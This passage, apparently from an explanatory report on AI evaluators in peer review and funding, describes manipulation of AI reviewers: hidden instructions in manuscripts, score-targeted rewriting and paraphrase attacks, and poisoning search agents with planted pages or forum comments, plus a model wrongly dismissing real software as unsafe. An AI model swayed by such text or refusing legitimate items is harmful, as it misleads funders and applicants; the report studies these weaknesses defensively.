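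The models also mostly favoured the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. One shared ranking explained 68% to 73% of the variation in these figures across models. The average correlation was 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company, and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies.

GPT-5 mini's preferences depended on the content of the abstracts. They barely changed when other models reworded every title and abstract. When the researchers moved an abstract to a record with a different invented author and year, the preference moved with it.

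The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. But the tasks were different, and a general methods paper can be useful to cite in a review without being the bigger contribution. Alemohammad and colleagues did not measure novelty either, so their experiment is evidence that models have similar preferences, but not that they prefer conventional work.

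Eight experts did the same task for 53 of the prompts. The top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random choice on this smaller set. On the same prompts, those papers' share of the models' citations was 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts had only picked papers, while the models had also written text, so the researchers reran the models asking only for a list and found that the concentration remained.

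The experts did not necessarily choose better. Someone picking at random would have done just as well on this test, and the experts' combined choices showed no detectable stable preference. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. Pooling the choices of people with strong but different tastes can also make it look as if they have no preference. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the experts could have had a preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's without the test detecting it.

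Mixing models helped less than a funder might hope. The researchers measured how much more the models' reference lists overlapped than random lists would. Dividing the work equally among all eleven models left 72% of this excess. The researchers then used half of the prompts to find the best mixture, which left 55% of the average model's excess when tested on the other half. This mixture used only the three models with the weakest preferences, and the best of those three left 60% by itself.

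When there was no limit on how many papers the models could cite, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no detectable favouritism. A shared preference may therefore do little harm unless places or money are scarce.

A longer version of the experiment added papers written by the models to the pool. Eight models' preferences had a correlation of 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the AI-written ones. The models may have absorbed a common opinion of the published literature, in which case they might disagree more about new submissions. But AI-written papers may differ from new human work in other ways, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where the shared preferences come from.

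### Losing the second opinion

When one journal rejects a paper, its authors can try another. Suppose each of five funders has a 30% chance of recognising the value of an unconventional project. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If all five rely on the same evaluator, or on evaluators that always agree, that chance is 30%.

The same problem limits what a panel of models can do. If *n* models make errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging this many independent models:

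*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With eight models and a correlation of 0.3, the answer is about 2.6. Even a thousand models would be worth only 3.3.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed, so upgrading every model on a panel could make the panel less diverse.

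Models sometimes fail together because the question is hard. In a small independent working paper, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) examined 27,842 test items and found that most of the models' tendency to fail together disappeared after adjusting for difficulty. This helps explain the errors, but if unconventional work is harder to judge, several models can still misjudge the same applicant.

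*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues' eight-model study of peer review, found the same problem in scores for papers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. The researchers tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

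The Cat Anomaly describes a case from this study in which nine AI systems had to make the final decision on a paper that a conference had rejected. After reading reviews written by other AI systems, all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it.

The conference may have been wrong, although the article's headline says the AI systems agreed on the wrong answer. NeurIPS committees have rejected about half of each other's accepted papers, and King and Worthington's judges preferred AI reviews to those of paid experts. The human reviewers may have found a serious flaw that the AI reviewers missed, or they may have persuaded the nine systems not to accept a good paper. Either way, the unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it looked, because all nine systems had relied on AI-written reviews. We also learn little about unconventional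 research from this case, since the AI systems were more generous than the conference.

A funder can't tell from evaluators' agreement what they all missed, but it can estimate how much. In a worked example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those. Each reviewer is the only one to nominate 30 of the 120, each pair nominates 6 that the third does not, and all three nominate 12.

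Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If those two reviewers' choices were independent, they would both have missed about 30 × 30 / 6, or 150. If they tend to overlook the same papers, the number would be higher. The three reviewers therefore found 120 of at least 270 acceptable papers, or at most 44%. If experts read a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, they should expect to find at least 36 acceptable ones. A funder could then check whether those papers were more unconventional than the ones the AI reviewers had picked.

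### Human reviewers and novelty

People also seem to mark down very novel work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that no earlier paper in PubMed, a database of medical research, had used together.

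After adjusting for the field, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, but the relationship was curved. At low levels of novelty, scores rose with novelty, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomise novelty or rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

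They also found that reviewers scored proposals close to their own expertise about a point lower than those furthest from it, perhaps because experts notice more flaws. Hiding names did not prevent either effect.

An AI that copied human reviewers perfectly would therefore probably penalize novelty too. Zhang and colleagues' model chose papers that were even less novel than the ones humans chose, but the two studies covered different fields and measured novelty differently, so the penalties can't be added together. A funder deciding what to support can reasonably be somewhat cautious about novel proposals, because an untried plan may be more likely to fail. That caution is harder to justify when the funder is rewarding work that has already succeeded.

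### Hindsight and a fair test

An AI evaluator that gives high scores to papers that were rejected and later became famous doesn't necessarily have better judgement than the reviewers who rejected them. It has probably learned from the papers, their reviews and years of praise. For this reason, *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) studied AI reviews of new ICLR 2027 submissions instead of papers from 2021 to 2024.

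Removing the authors' names would not solve this, because the model could still recognise the idea. Even if it didn't, the idea would no longer be unconventional. Hundreds of later papers may have copied its methods and vocabulary, so a paper that looked bizarre to its first reviewers looks normal to a model trained on them. The choice of papers is also biased, because nobody collects the strange rejected papers that came to nothing, so a model that praised every rejected paper would pass.

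A fair test would start with several thousand new submissions that the models could not have seen in training. Several models and a panel of human reviewers would score them, and the organisers would store the scores in secret. Separate experts would rate how unconventional each submission was, alongside the automatic measures. The organisers would then fund a random sample regardless of score, so that neither the AI's nor the reviewers' preferences decided which ideas got funded.

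Five and ten years later, experts who had not seen the scores would judge what each funded project had achieved. The organisers could fit this equation to the results:

later value = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × novelty

If *c* is positive, unconventional projects turned out better than conventional ones with the same score, so the evaluator marked them down too much. If *c* is negative, the evaluator was too generous to them. With novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, a *c* of 0.8 would mean the most unconventional projects were worth 0.8 points more than conventional ones with the same score. Fitting the equation again with the human reviewers' scores would show whether people or models were fairer to unconventional work. The organisers should also check how many of the few most valuable projects each evaluator scored poorly, because *c* reflects an average and could be near zero even if the evaluator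 missed a breakthrough.

A quicker version would train a model only on text written before, say, 2013 and have it score papers submitted that year. Researchers already know what became of many of those papers, but that information would not be in the model's training data. The model would have less text to learn from than a current one, so a poor result might not apply to current evaluators. The test would still be much better than having a current model score papers whose success is already described in its training data.

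## Can a score be raised by rewriting the submission?

An applicant who has no time left to improve the work can still change how it reads. Researchers measure how much this changes the score by having an AI evaluator score a submission before and after they edit only its presentation. Almost all of these experiments used AI reviewers of scientific papers.

Some increase may be fair, since a clearly written paper is more useful to its readers. What matters is whether the score rises by more than the contribution's true value. If S is the score and V the true value, the undeserved part of the increase is

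[S(after) − S(before)] − [V(after) − V(before)]

Suppose an edit raises the AI's score by 1.2 points, while careful experts would raise theirs by only 0.3. The other 0.9 points are undeserved. If two people did equally good work that would have scored 5 each, and $10,000 is divided in proportion to their scores, a rise of 1.2 points for one of them would change an even split into $5,536 and $4,464.

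Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used a similar definition. They looked for rewordings that raise the AI's score a lot but barely change expert reviewers' consensus. They assumed, but did not test, that the experts' view would stay the same.

In July 2025 *Nature* reported that some authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts. According to Li and colleagues, the conferences ICML, ICLR and CVPR now treat this as misconduct and can reject a paper for it without review. Edits that change only the presentation don't break these rules, because authors are free to choose how they describe their work.

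### Rewording the abstract

Li and colleagues took 40 papers rejected by ICLR, 40 rejected by Agents4Science (a conference that accepts AI-written papers), and 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. They changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text of the conference papers. An LLM reworded the abstracts in three ways. One kept the exact meaning, another rewrote the abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third emphasized the contribution more. A search kept the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest.

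At least one kind of rewording raised the average score across eight reviews by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the 80 rejected papers. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of rewording. Each paper had three chances to pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, so up to 15% could have passed by luck if rewording did nothing. The average gains cover only the papers that passed. If the other papers' scores stayed the same, the average gain over all 80 would be about 0.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

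The effect was weaker for the *Nature Communications* papers, where the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. Four of the 20 papers passed with Gemini 3 Flash. One passed with GPT-5.4 Mini, which is about the number expected by chance.

The rewording took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. It also worked on reviewers it had not been tuned for, including the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an applicant does not need to know which model a funder uses. Fewer papers gained with these reviewers, but those that did gained about as much as with the reviewers it was tuned for. Spending more may also help. Li and colleagues spent about 17 times as much on one paper that had resisted the first attempt, and its rating rose by about another point.

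### Rewriting everything except the evidence

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, assembled over 500 unpublished preprints in machine learning and related fields. They let an AI system rewrite each paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also reword the description of the methods, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or numerical results. The system revised each paper up to eight times in response to comments from an AI reviewer.

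| Reviewer | Average before | Average after | Gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain across the three reviewers was 1.21 points out of 10. Yang and colleagues count a gain of at least 1 point as a success, which gives a success rate of 75.1%.

That rate is not comparable with Li and colleagues' 38% because the two studies define success differently. A steady gain of half a point would count as a success only for Li and colleagues, while a gain of a full point in very erratic scores could count only for Yang and colleagues. The average gains aren't comparable either, because Yang and colleagues averaged over every paper and Li and colleagues only over the successes.

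Papers tuned for one model and scored by another gained 0.88 points on average, compared with 1.42 for papers scored by the model they were tuned for. Self-preference for AI-written text may explain part of the difference. The smallest gain was 0.13 points, for papers tuned for GPT-5-mini and scored by Sonnet 4.5.

### Winning praise and answering criticism

Yang and colleagues had a separate model compare the reviews from before and after each round of edits. Reviewers became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds and less positive in 12.4%. Their criticisms became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, the reviewer both praised the paper more and criticised it more harshly.

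A likely reason is that an author can always make a strength more prominent, but many criticisms are about missing evidence, which the edits could not supply. Trying to answer such a criticism may just draw attention to it. The criticisms became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose, so extra praise can outweigh harsher criticism.

The most effective edits changed what the paper seemed to contribute. Rounds that repositioned the paper against earlier work produced a new best version 49.3% of the time, and rounds that expanded the discussion did so 44.9% of the time. The rate was 30.8% across all rounds and 27.8% for rounds that polished sentences. The system chose its own edits and often combined several, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each. Expanding the discussion also makes a paper longer, and some evaluators reward length.

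One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite that added no new research. The reviewer had criticized the original for using only two datasets. The rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer repeated that phrase as a strength, while still mentioning the narrow testing in milder terms. Three of the reviewer's six original criticisms disappeared.

Even with rewriting, papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to stall at scores of around 5.0 to 5.5, below the 6 that marks a borderline acceptance.

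### Does clearer writing deserve the points?

Good editing should help a paper. Yang and colleagues tried other kinds of rewriting on a subset of the papers to see how much of the gain ordinary editing could explain.

| Kind of rewriting | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewrites of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated ordinary revision of the whole paper | 0.90 | 0.55 |
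| Repeated revision aimed at the score | 1.53 | 1.02 |

One thorough rewrite earned less than a quarter of the gain. It should have earned most of it if the higher scores were simply a reward for better prose. The ICML position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain of 0.45 points from a single AI rewrite, which also made the papers more alike.

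But repeated ordinary revision, with no aim of gaming the reviewer, earned over half of the full gain. This revision also expanded discussions and highlighted contributions. An author who followed an AI's advice on presentation could therefore get much of the gain without meaning to manipulate anyone.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) provides better evidence that clarity is not the whole explanation. On unsuccessful ICLR submissions, plain paraphrases of the abstract raised the average score from 4.2 to 4.6. When a search selected paraphrases for their scores, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote them. Three doctoral students compared 64 of the paraphrased abstracts with the originals and found that the selected paraphrases kept the meaning about as well as the plain ones and read about as naturally.

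Yang and colleagues' own check was less reassuring. Three people compared 30 original papers with the rewritten versions, without knowing which was which, and judged that only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 (different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup averaged 1.93 and the methods 1.87, but the main claims averaged only 0.97. Many rewritten papers therefore made different claims from the same evidence. A careful reviewer should have lowered the score if the claims had grown stronger, but some extra credit was fair if the system had trimmed exaggerations. The ratings don't show which happened more often.

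Li and colleagues point out that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and that their rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals. But their fluency test measured only how predictable the words were to an old language model. The kind of rewrite that worked best was also meant to be clearer and more precise, so some of the gain may have been deserved.

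None of these studies had human reviewers score the rewritten papers. Directly measuring how much of the score increase is undeserved would require giving each expert either the original or the rewritten version at random, then comparing the rise in the experts' average score with the rise in the AI's. The experts' scores would probably change a little, because people respond to style too.

### Confident and cautious wording

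In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested particular features of style on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. An LLM rewrote each paper to sound more confident or more cautious, and to sound more or less like the work of a native English speaker. Six AI reviewers then scored the versions separately.

All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, 1.3 to 7 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Native-sounding English, with a richer vocabulary and more varied sentences, made almost no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that AI reviewers reward good prose.

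Most of the gap between the confident and cautious versions came from lower scores for the cautious ones. These had 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, nine times as many as the originals. They scored below the originals with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly above the originals with only two. Someone who already writes normally would therefore gain little by sounding more certain, but someone scrupulous about uncertainty could lose a place or some money. However, a reader can reasonably trust a result less when its authors sound unsure.

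### Do newer and larger models resist better?

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five AI reviewers on 4,200 versions of 120 ICLR papers. They strengthened or weakened six features of the writing, and for most versions did not use a reviewer's feedback to improve the result, which may be why their effects were smaller. Emphasising a paper's favourable comparisons raised its score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Making a paper sound more novel raised its score by 0.19 points, and making it sound less novel lowered it by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary had almost no effect.

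When Claude Opus 4.8 improved all six features at once, the scores GPT-5 mini gave rose by 0.47 points, while those GPT-5.5 gave rose by only 0.09. Claude Sonnet 5 gave many of the rewrites with a single change lower scores than the originals. Yang and colleagues' figures also suggest that rewriting raises newer models' scores less. Papers tuned for Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.20 points when Sonnet 4.5 scored them, but 1.93 when the older Sonnet 4 did.

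However, newer models are not always harder to sway. Of the six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest, but its scores also varied most from run to run, which can hide a preference. None of these studies tested a GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, and a funder would have to test the model it plans to use.

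That test should measure more than the average change in score. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, edited the abstracts of 300 ICLR papers in several ways. Most of the seven AI reviewers lowered their scores slightly on average, but papers with low initial scores tended to gain and those with high initial scores tended to lose.

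Chen and colleagues see this as a hidden weakness. They argue that it cannot be the usual drift of extreme scores towards the average, because they had switched off the models' randomness. But a model with no randomness can still score a paper unusually low because of an accident of wording, and then almost any rewording will raise the score. Li, Wang and colleagues found that very low scores rose even after edits meant to make a paper less appealing, which supports this explanation. An applicant could still benefit by rewording an unluckily low-scoring submission until its score rose.

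### Scoring the evidence before the framing

Telling the evaluator not to reward presentation does not seem to work. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in stricter instructions that also required concrete evidence for high ratings. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but rewriting changed them about as much as before.

Spot checks might deter fraud, but they would not deter rewriting, because there is no offence to penalise. Yang and colleagues add that the same edit can be honest or misleading. A revised description of earlier work may fairly show how the paper relates to that work or may exaggerate the paper's novelty, and a checker has to understand the research to tell which.

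Hiding which model does the scoring reduces the gain from rewriting but does not eliminate it. In Kaneko's experiment, the original abstracts averaged 2.7. Those tuned for another model averaged between 3.2 and 3.8, and those tuned for the model that scored them averaged between 4.2 and 4.5.

The funder could also have an LLM rewrite every submission before scoring it, which would remove some of the wording applicants chose for effect. Kaneko found that this helped only partly. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) tested a similar defence on chatbot answers and reports that it worked in some simple cases, but that it costs more and can distort normal answers or remove useful signals. Adjusting the scores statistically for 18 features of style did not stop the manipulation.

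The design of the evaluator may matter more. Chen and colleagues found that raising the scores of low-scoring papers was much harder with TreeReview, which works through a branching set of questions about a paper, than with the other systems. MARG, which divides the review among several AI agents, gave scores that were among the easiest to raise.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring the methods, experiments and results before judging the writing, but did not test this. Other researchers have built tools that do part of this by looking for unsupported claims. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims against earlier research and by running its code. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) compares a paper's claims of novelty with its methods section, and *RIGOURATE* (2026) measures how far the abstract and introduction overstate the evidence. To find out whether rewriting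 a paper changes these tools' results, someone would have to run the original and rewritten versions through them and compare.

A funder could score the evidence alone, then let the rest of the submission raise the score by up to half a point but never lower it. Rewriting the introduction and discussion, however persuasively, could then add no more than that. Applicants could still try to raise their scores by rewording their methods. The AI would also have to give experiments proper weight, which some older reviewing systems barely did, and it might undervalue a result whose importance only the introduction explains.

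## Can a score be raised by changing what the evaluator finds online?

Besides rewriting their submission, a person may be able to change the web pages that an evaluator reads about them. This matters only if the evaluator searches the web, as the LLMs did before comparing projects for Deep Funding. Most experiments on the subject tested whether an AI would recommend an invented product, so they measure how easily planted pages influence an AI but not how many points such a page would add to a person's score.

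### How a page reaches the evaluator

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI search systems choose their evidence. A search engine first finds pages that seem relevant, often by matching keywords. The system then ranks those pages by how closely they match the question and gives the top few to the LLM. An agent, an LLM that decides what to search for, may repeat this several times and open only the pages whose titles or extracts look useful.

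A page can match a question closely without being accurate. If an evaluator searches for the most important maintainers of a project, a blog post with those words in its title may rank above the project's record of who fixed what. The LLM then has to judge how reliable each page is, usually without information about who wrote it or why.

Companies now sell generative engine optimisation, which means writing web content so that AI search systems will find, cite or recommend it. According to Wen and colleagues, these companies repeatedly question live AI systems, track how often the answers mention their clients, and use the results to write more content. Much of this is ordinary publicity, and a clear page about real work can help an evaluator, but people with little real work to describe can buy the same services.

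Inventing a reputation is easiest when the person is little known. If an evaluator reads nine genuine pages about a famous developer and one false page, the false page is a tenth of the evidence. With only two genuine pages, it is a third, and with none, it is all the evaluator finds. What the model learned in training is unlikely to contradict the false page, because models retain little about people whose work has attracted little attention.

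### An invented hot dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for a personal website. It ranked Germain first, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes Germain's account of what followed. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude "wasn't fooled". The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

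Despite that post's title, the article probably did not need to enter any model's training data. Developers take much longer than a day to train and release a model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this topic, so a single page can easily dominate the results. It also leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the article.

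Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests this was because several other pages had by then repeated the original claim, including the BBC article that explained it was false. If that is right, even a correction can make a false claim look better supported.

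The companies told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google's AI answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source. These answers do not prove that either system had become harder to fool, because by then a search would have found plenty of articles about the hoax. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop. When Scientific American's interviewer asked Google about it, its AI repeated the details, including an officer who directs traffic with three hoops spinning.

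Germain cites a study in which, for about 44% of searches for the best of something, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. A contributor could just as easily publish a list of a project's top contributors and put themselves first.

### Planted pages in controlled tests

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the problem without putting false pages on the real web. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, intercepted the models' searches, and replaced one or three of the ten results with invented pages that promoted a particular product or service. They then counted how often the final answer recommended that product or service.

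| Model | All planted pages | Three pages citing one another |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 37.2% |

An evaluator that ignores every hidden instruction can still accept false evidence. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, but a single page that posed as an authority succeeded in 14.2%, and three separate pages that agreed with each other succeeded in 24.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of this last method rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source had almost no effect, and neither did moving the planted pages up or down the list of results.

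Asking a model to check its own answer may not help much. When planted pages fooled models on the questions about consumer technology, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. A separate model that was not told about the planted pages rated the same answers at 0.30.

The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. The GPT models searched little and appeared to rely on what they had learned in training. That approach would not protect an evaluator from false pages about someone not covered in its training data.

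A smaller test with unfamiliar software fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues asked both models which add-ons to install for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, and planted pages about add-ons that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented add-on in all ten cases, while Claude rejected it in all ten. Without the planted pages, Claude still gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. It rejected no real software in 11 tests with other products, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. A suspicious evaluator could still make the same mistake about a genuine project that few people have written about.

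### One comment on a popular thread

A planted page can mislead someone only if it appears in search results, and Chen and colleagues assumed that it would. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines an easier method, which is to add a sentence to a page that AI systems already use. The paper studies deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

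In one study, three open systems were given 176 questions on 11 topics, and 17% to 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. The systems often retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the search results privately, without changing the real pages. In one example, they added a sentence about an invented Mexican restaurant to the extract from a Reddit thread, and the agent described the restaurant as highly recommended in its report. Across topics, when they changed a single page by as few as 13 words, the altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs.

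The paper reports a success rate of 38% to 51% but defines it in two ways. The abstract defines it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, while the introduction counts only reports for which the search returned the altered extract, and gives the share of those that mentioned the promoted item. If the second definition is right, between about 22% and 39% of all reports mentioned the item. When the agent received whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the content, it mentioned the item in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved it.

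These figures come from open systems, because Zhang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's or Google's deep-research agents without planting false text on the live web. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to user-written pages. In a test based on 460 risky questions about medical supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

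A comment in a well-read forum thread could raise a person's score by crediting them with someone else's work. The comment could be one among hundreds of honest ones, and the person who gained from it would not need a website.

### Does more checking help?

In March 2026 a televised consumer-protection investigation planted many reviews, rankings and testimonials online for the "Apollo-9", a fitness tracker that did not exist. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang et al., 2026) uses a controlled version of this test to examine whether agents catch the deception if they keep searching.

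Ten models answered 120 shopping questions using a private collection of 72,039 real pages, plus 770 pages promoting invented brands. The false claims about these brands came in three forms: a bare assertion, an ordinary-looking guide or review, and a page with apparent certificates, test reports and customer ratings. Each model answered once with standard instructions and once with a warning about planted content. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which four of the models recommended an invented brand after seeing that brand.

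| Model | Standard instructions | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 32–38% | 11–24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30–52% | 17–33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33–48% | 33–49% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59–69% | 36–60% |

Claude was fooled much more often in this test than in the one by Chen and colleagues, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never fooled. The two tests used different Claude models, questions and planted pages, and Bi and colleagues counted a model as fooled even if it only said a brand was "worth considering". So a perfect record on one test is weak evidence that a model will resist the next one. Neither study tested a GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

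With the warning, agents looked for and opened independent evidence about an invented brand in only 17% of runs, up from 2% without it. Warned agents did this equally often for all three forms of the claim, but they recommended the brand more often when pages offered apparent proof (38.6%) than when they made bare assertions (28.6%). Less scrutiny therefore doesn't explain the difference.

When agents checked, it usually worked. In 23 runs with a warning, an agent first accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence, and in 17 of these it dropped the brand. These runs are too few to compare the three forms of the claim, but they suggest that the main weakness was how rarely agents checked.

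Bi and colleagues also found that two models were less likely to recommend an invented brand when they could search repeatedly than when they were given one set of pages. Turning on explicit reasoning helped too, cutting the rate for Qwen3.8-27B from 43.3% to 23.5% when it also had a warning. With the warning, the models processed about a quarter more text on average, and all ten models gave slightly less useful answers.

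### Does generative engine optimisation work?

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto and colleagues, 2025), however, found that most techniques designed for AI search were largely ineffective when tested on question answering and product recommendation. Traditional search engine optimisation, which tries to move a page higher in the list that the LLM reads, worked better. The gains shrank as more of the competing pages used the same technique.

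The results are compatible because Puerto and colleagues mostly tested new ways of presenting existing content, while the planted pages contained false information. Rewriting a page about a maintainer in a confident tone gives an evaluator little new to consider, but adding an award the maintainer never won gives it a reason to raise the score.

Newer rewriting tools may be stronger. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested seven rewriting methods, some automated, that keep a page's facts the same. They report an average success rate of 50.32% across five models. But they rewrote one page at a time, so the test does not show what would happen if every competitor rewrote their pages too.

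When contributors share a fixed pot, competition limits how much they can gain by optimising their pages, but they may all have to waste effort on it just to keep their shares.

### How tea.xyz paid for empty software

The clearest evidence of how people act when their pay depends on their public record comes from tea.xyz, a scheme to reward open-source developers with cryptocurrency. Because it used an algorithmic ranking rather than an LLM judge, it shows how people respond to these rewards, but not whether they would have misled an LLM.

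Max Howell, who created the widely used package manager Homebrew and earned nothing from it, founded tea with Timothy Lewis. *What happened to tea* (2026) explains that the scheme gave each software package a score called teaRank, modelled on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A package scored higher when more packages depended on it. To claim the rewards, a developer added a small file with a cryptocurrency wallet address.

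A dependency can be good evidence that someone finds a package useful, but declaring one takes a single line of text, and registering a new package is free. *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) reports that tea used a logarithmic scale but did not publish the exact formula. Such a scale stops a few famous packages from taking almost all the rewards, but it also makes owning many packages with modest scores profitable.

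Suppose the score were just the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents. A real library with 1,000,000 dependents would score 6. A spammer could register 50 empty packages and publish 1,000 more that depend on all of them. Each of the 50 would score 3, for a total of 150, and the spammer would earn 25 times as much as the library's developer.

tea said it had two protections against this sort of thing. It limited how much influence a package could pass on and split that amount evenly among its dependencies, so long lists of dependencies would bring less. It also watched for changes in the number and arrangement of a package's dependents. Wyss and colleagues note that a patient spammer might avoid the second check by publishing packages at a natural-looking pace.

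In February 2024 tea opened a trial version in which people earned points they expected to exchange for tokens later. Some first proposed adding their own wallet addresses to other people's projects. Howell called these proposals "disgusting and counter productive", and tea announced safeguards. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *tea.xyz causes open source software spam problems again*, people then turned to publishing masses of empty packages.

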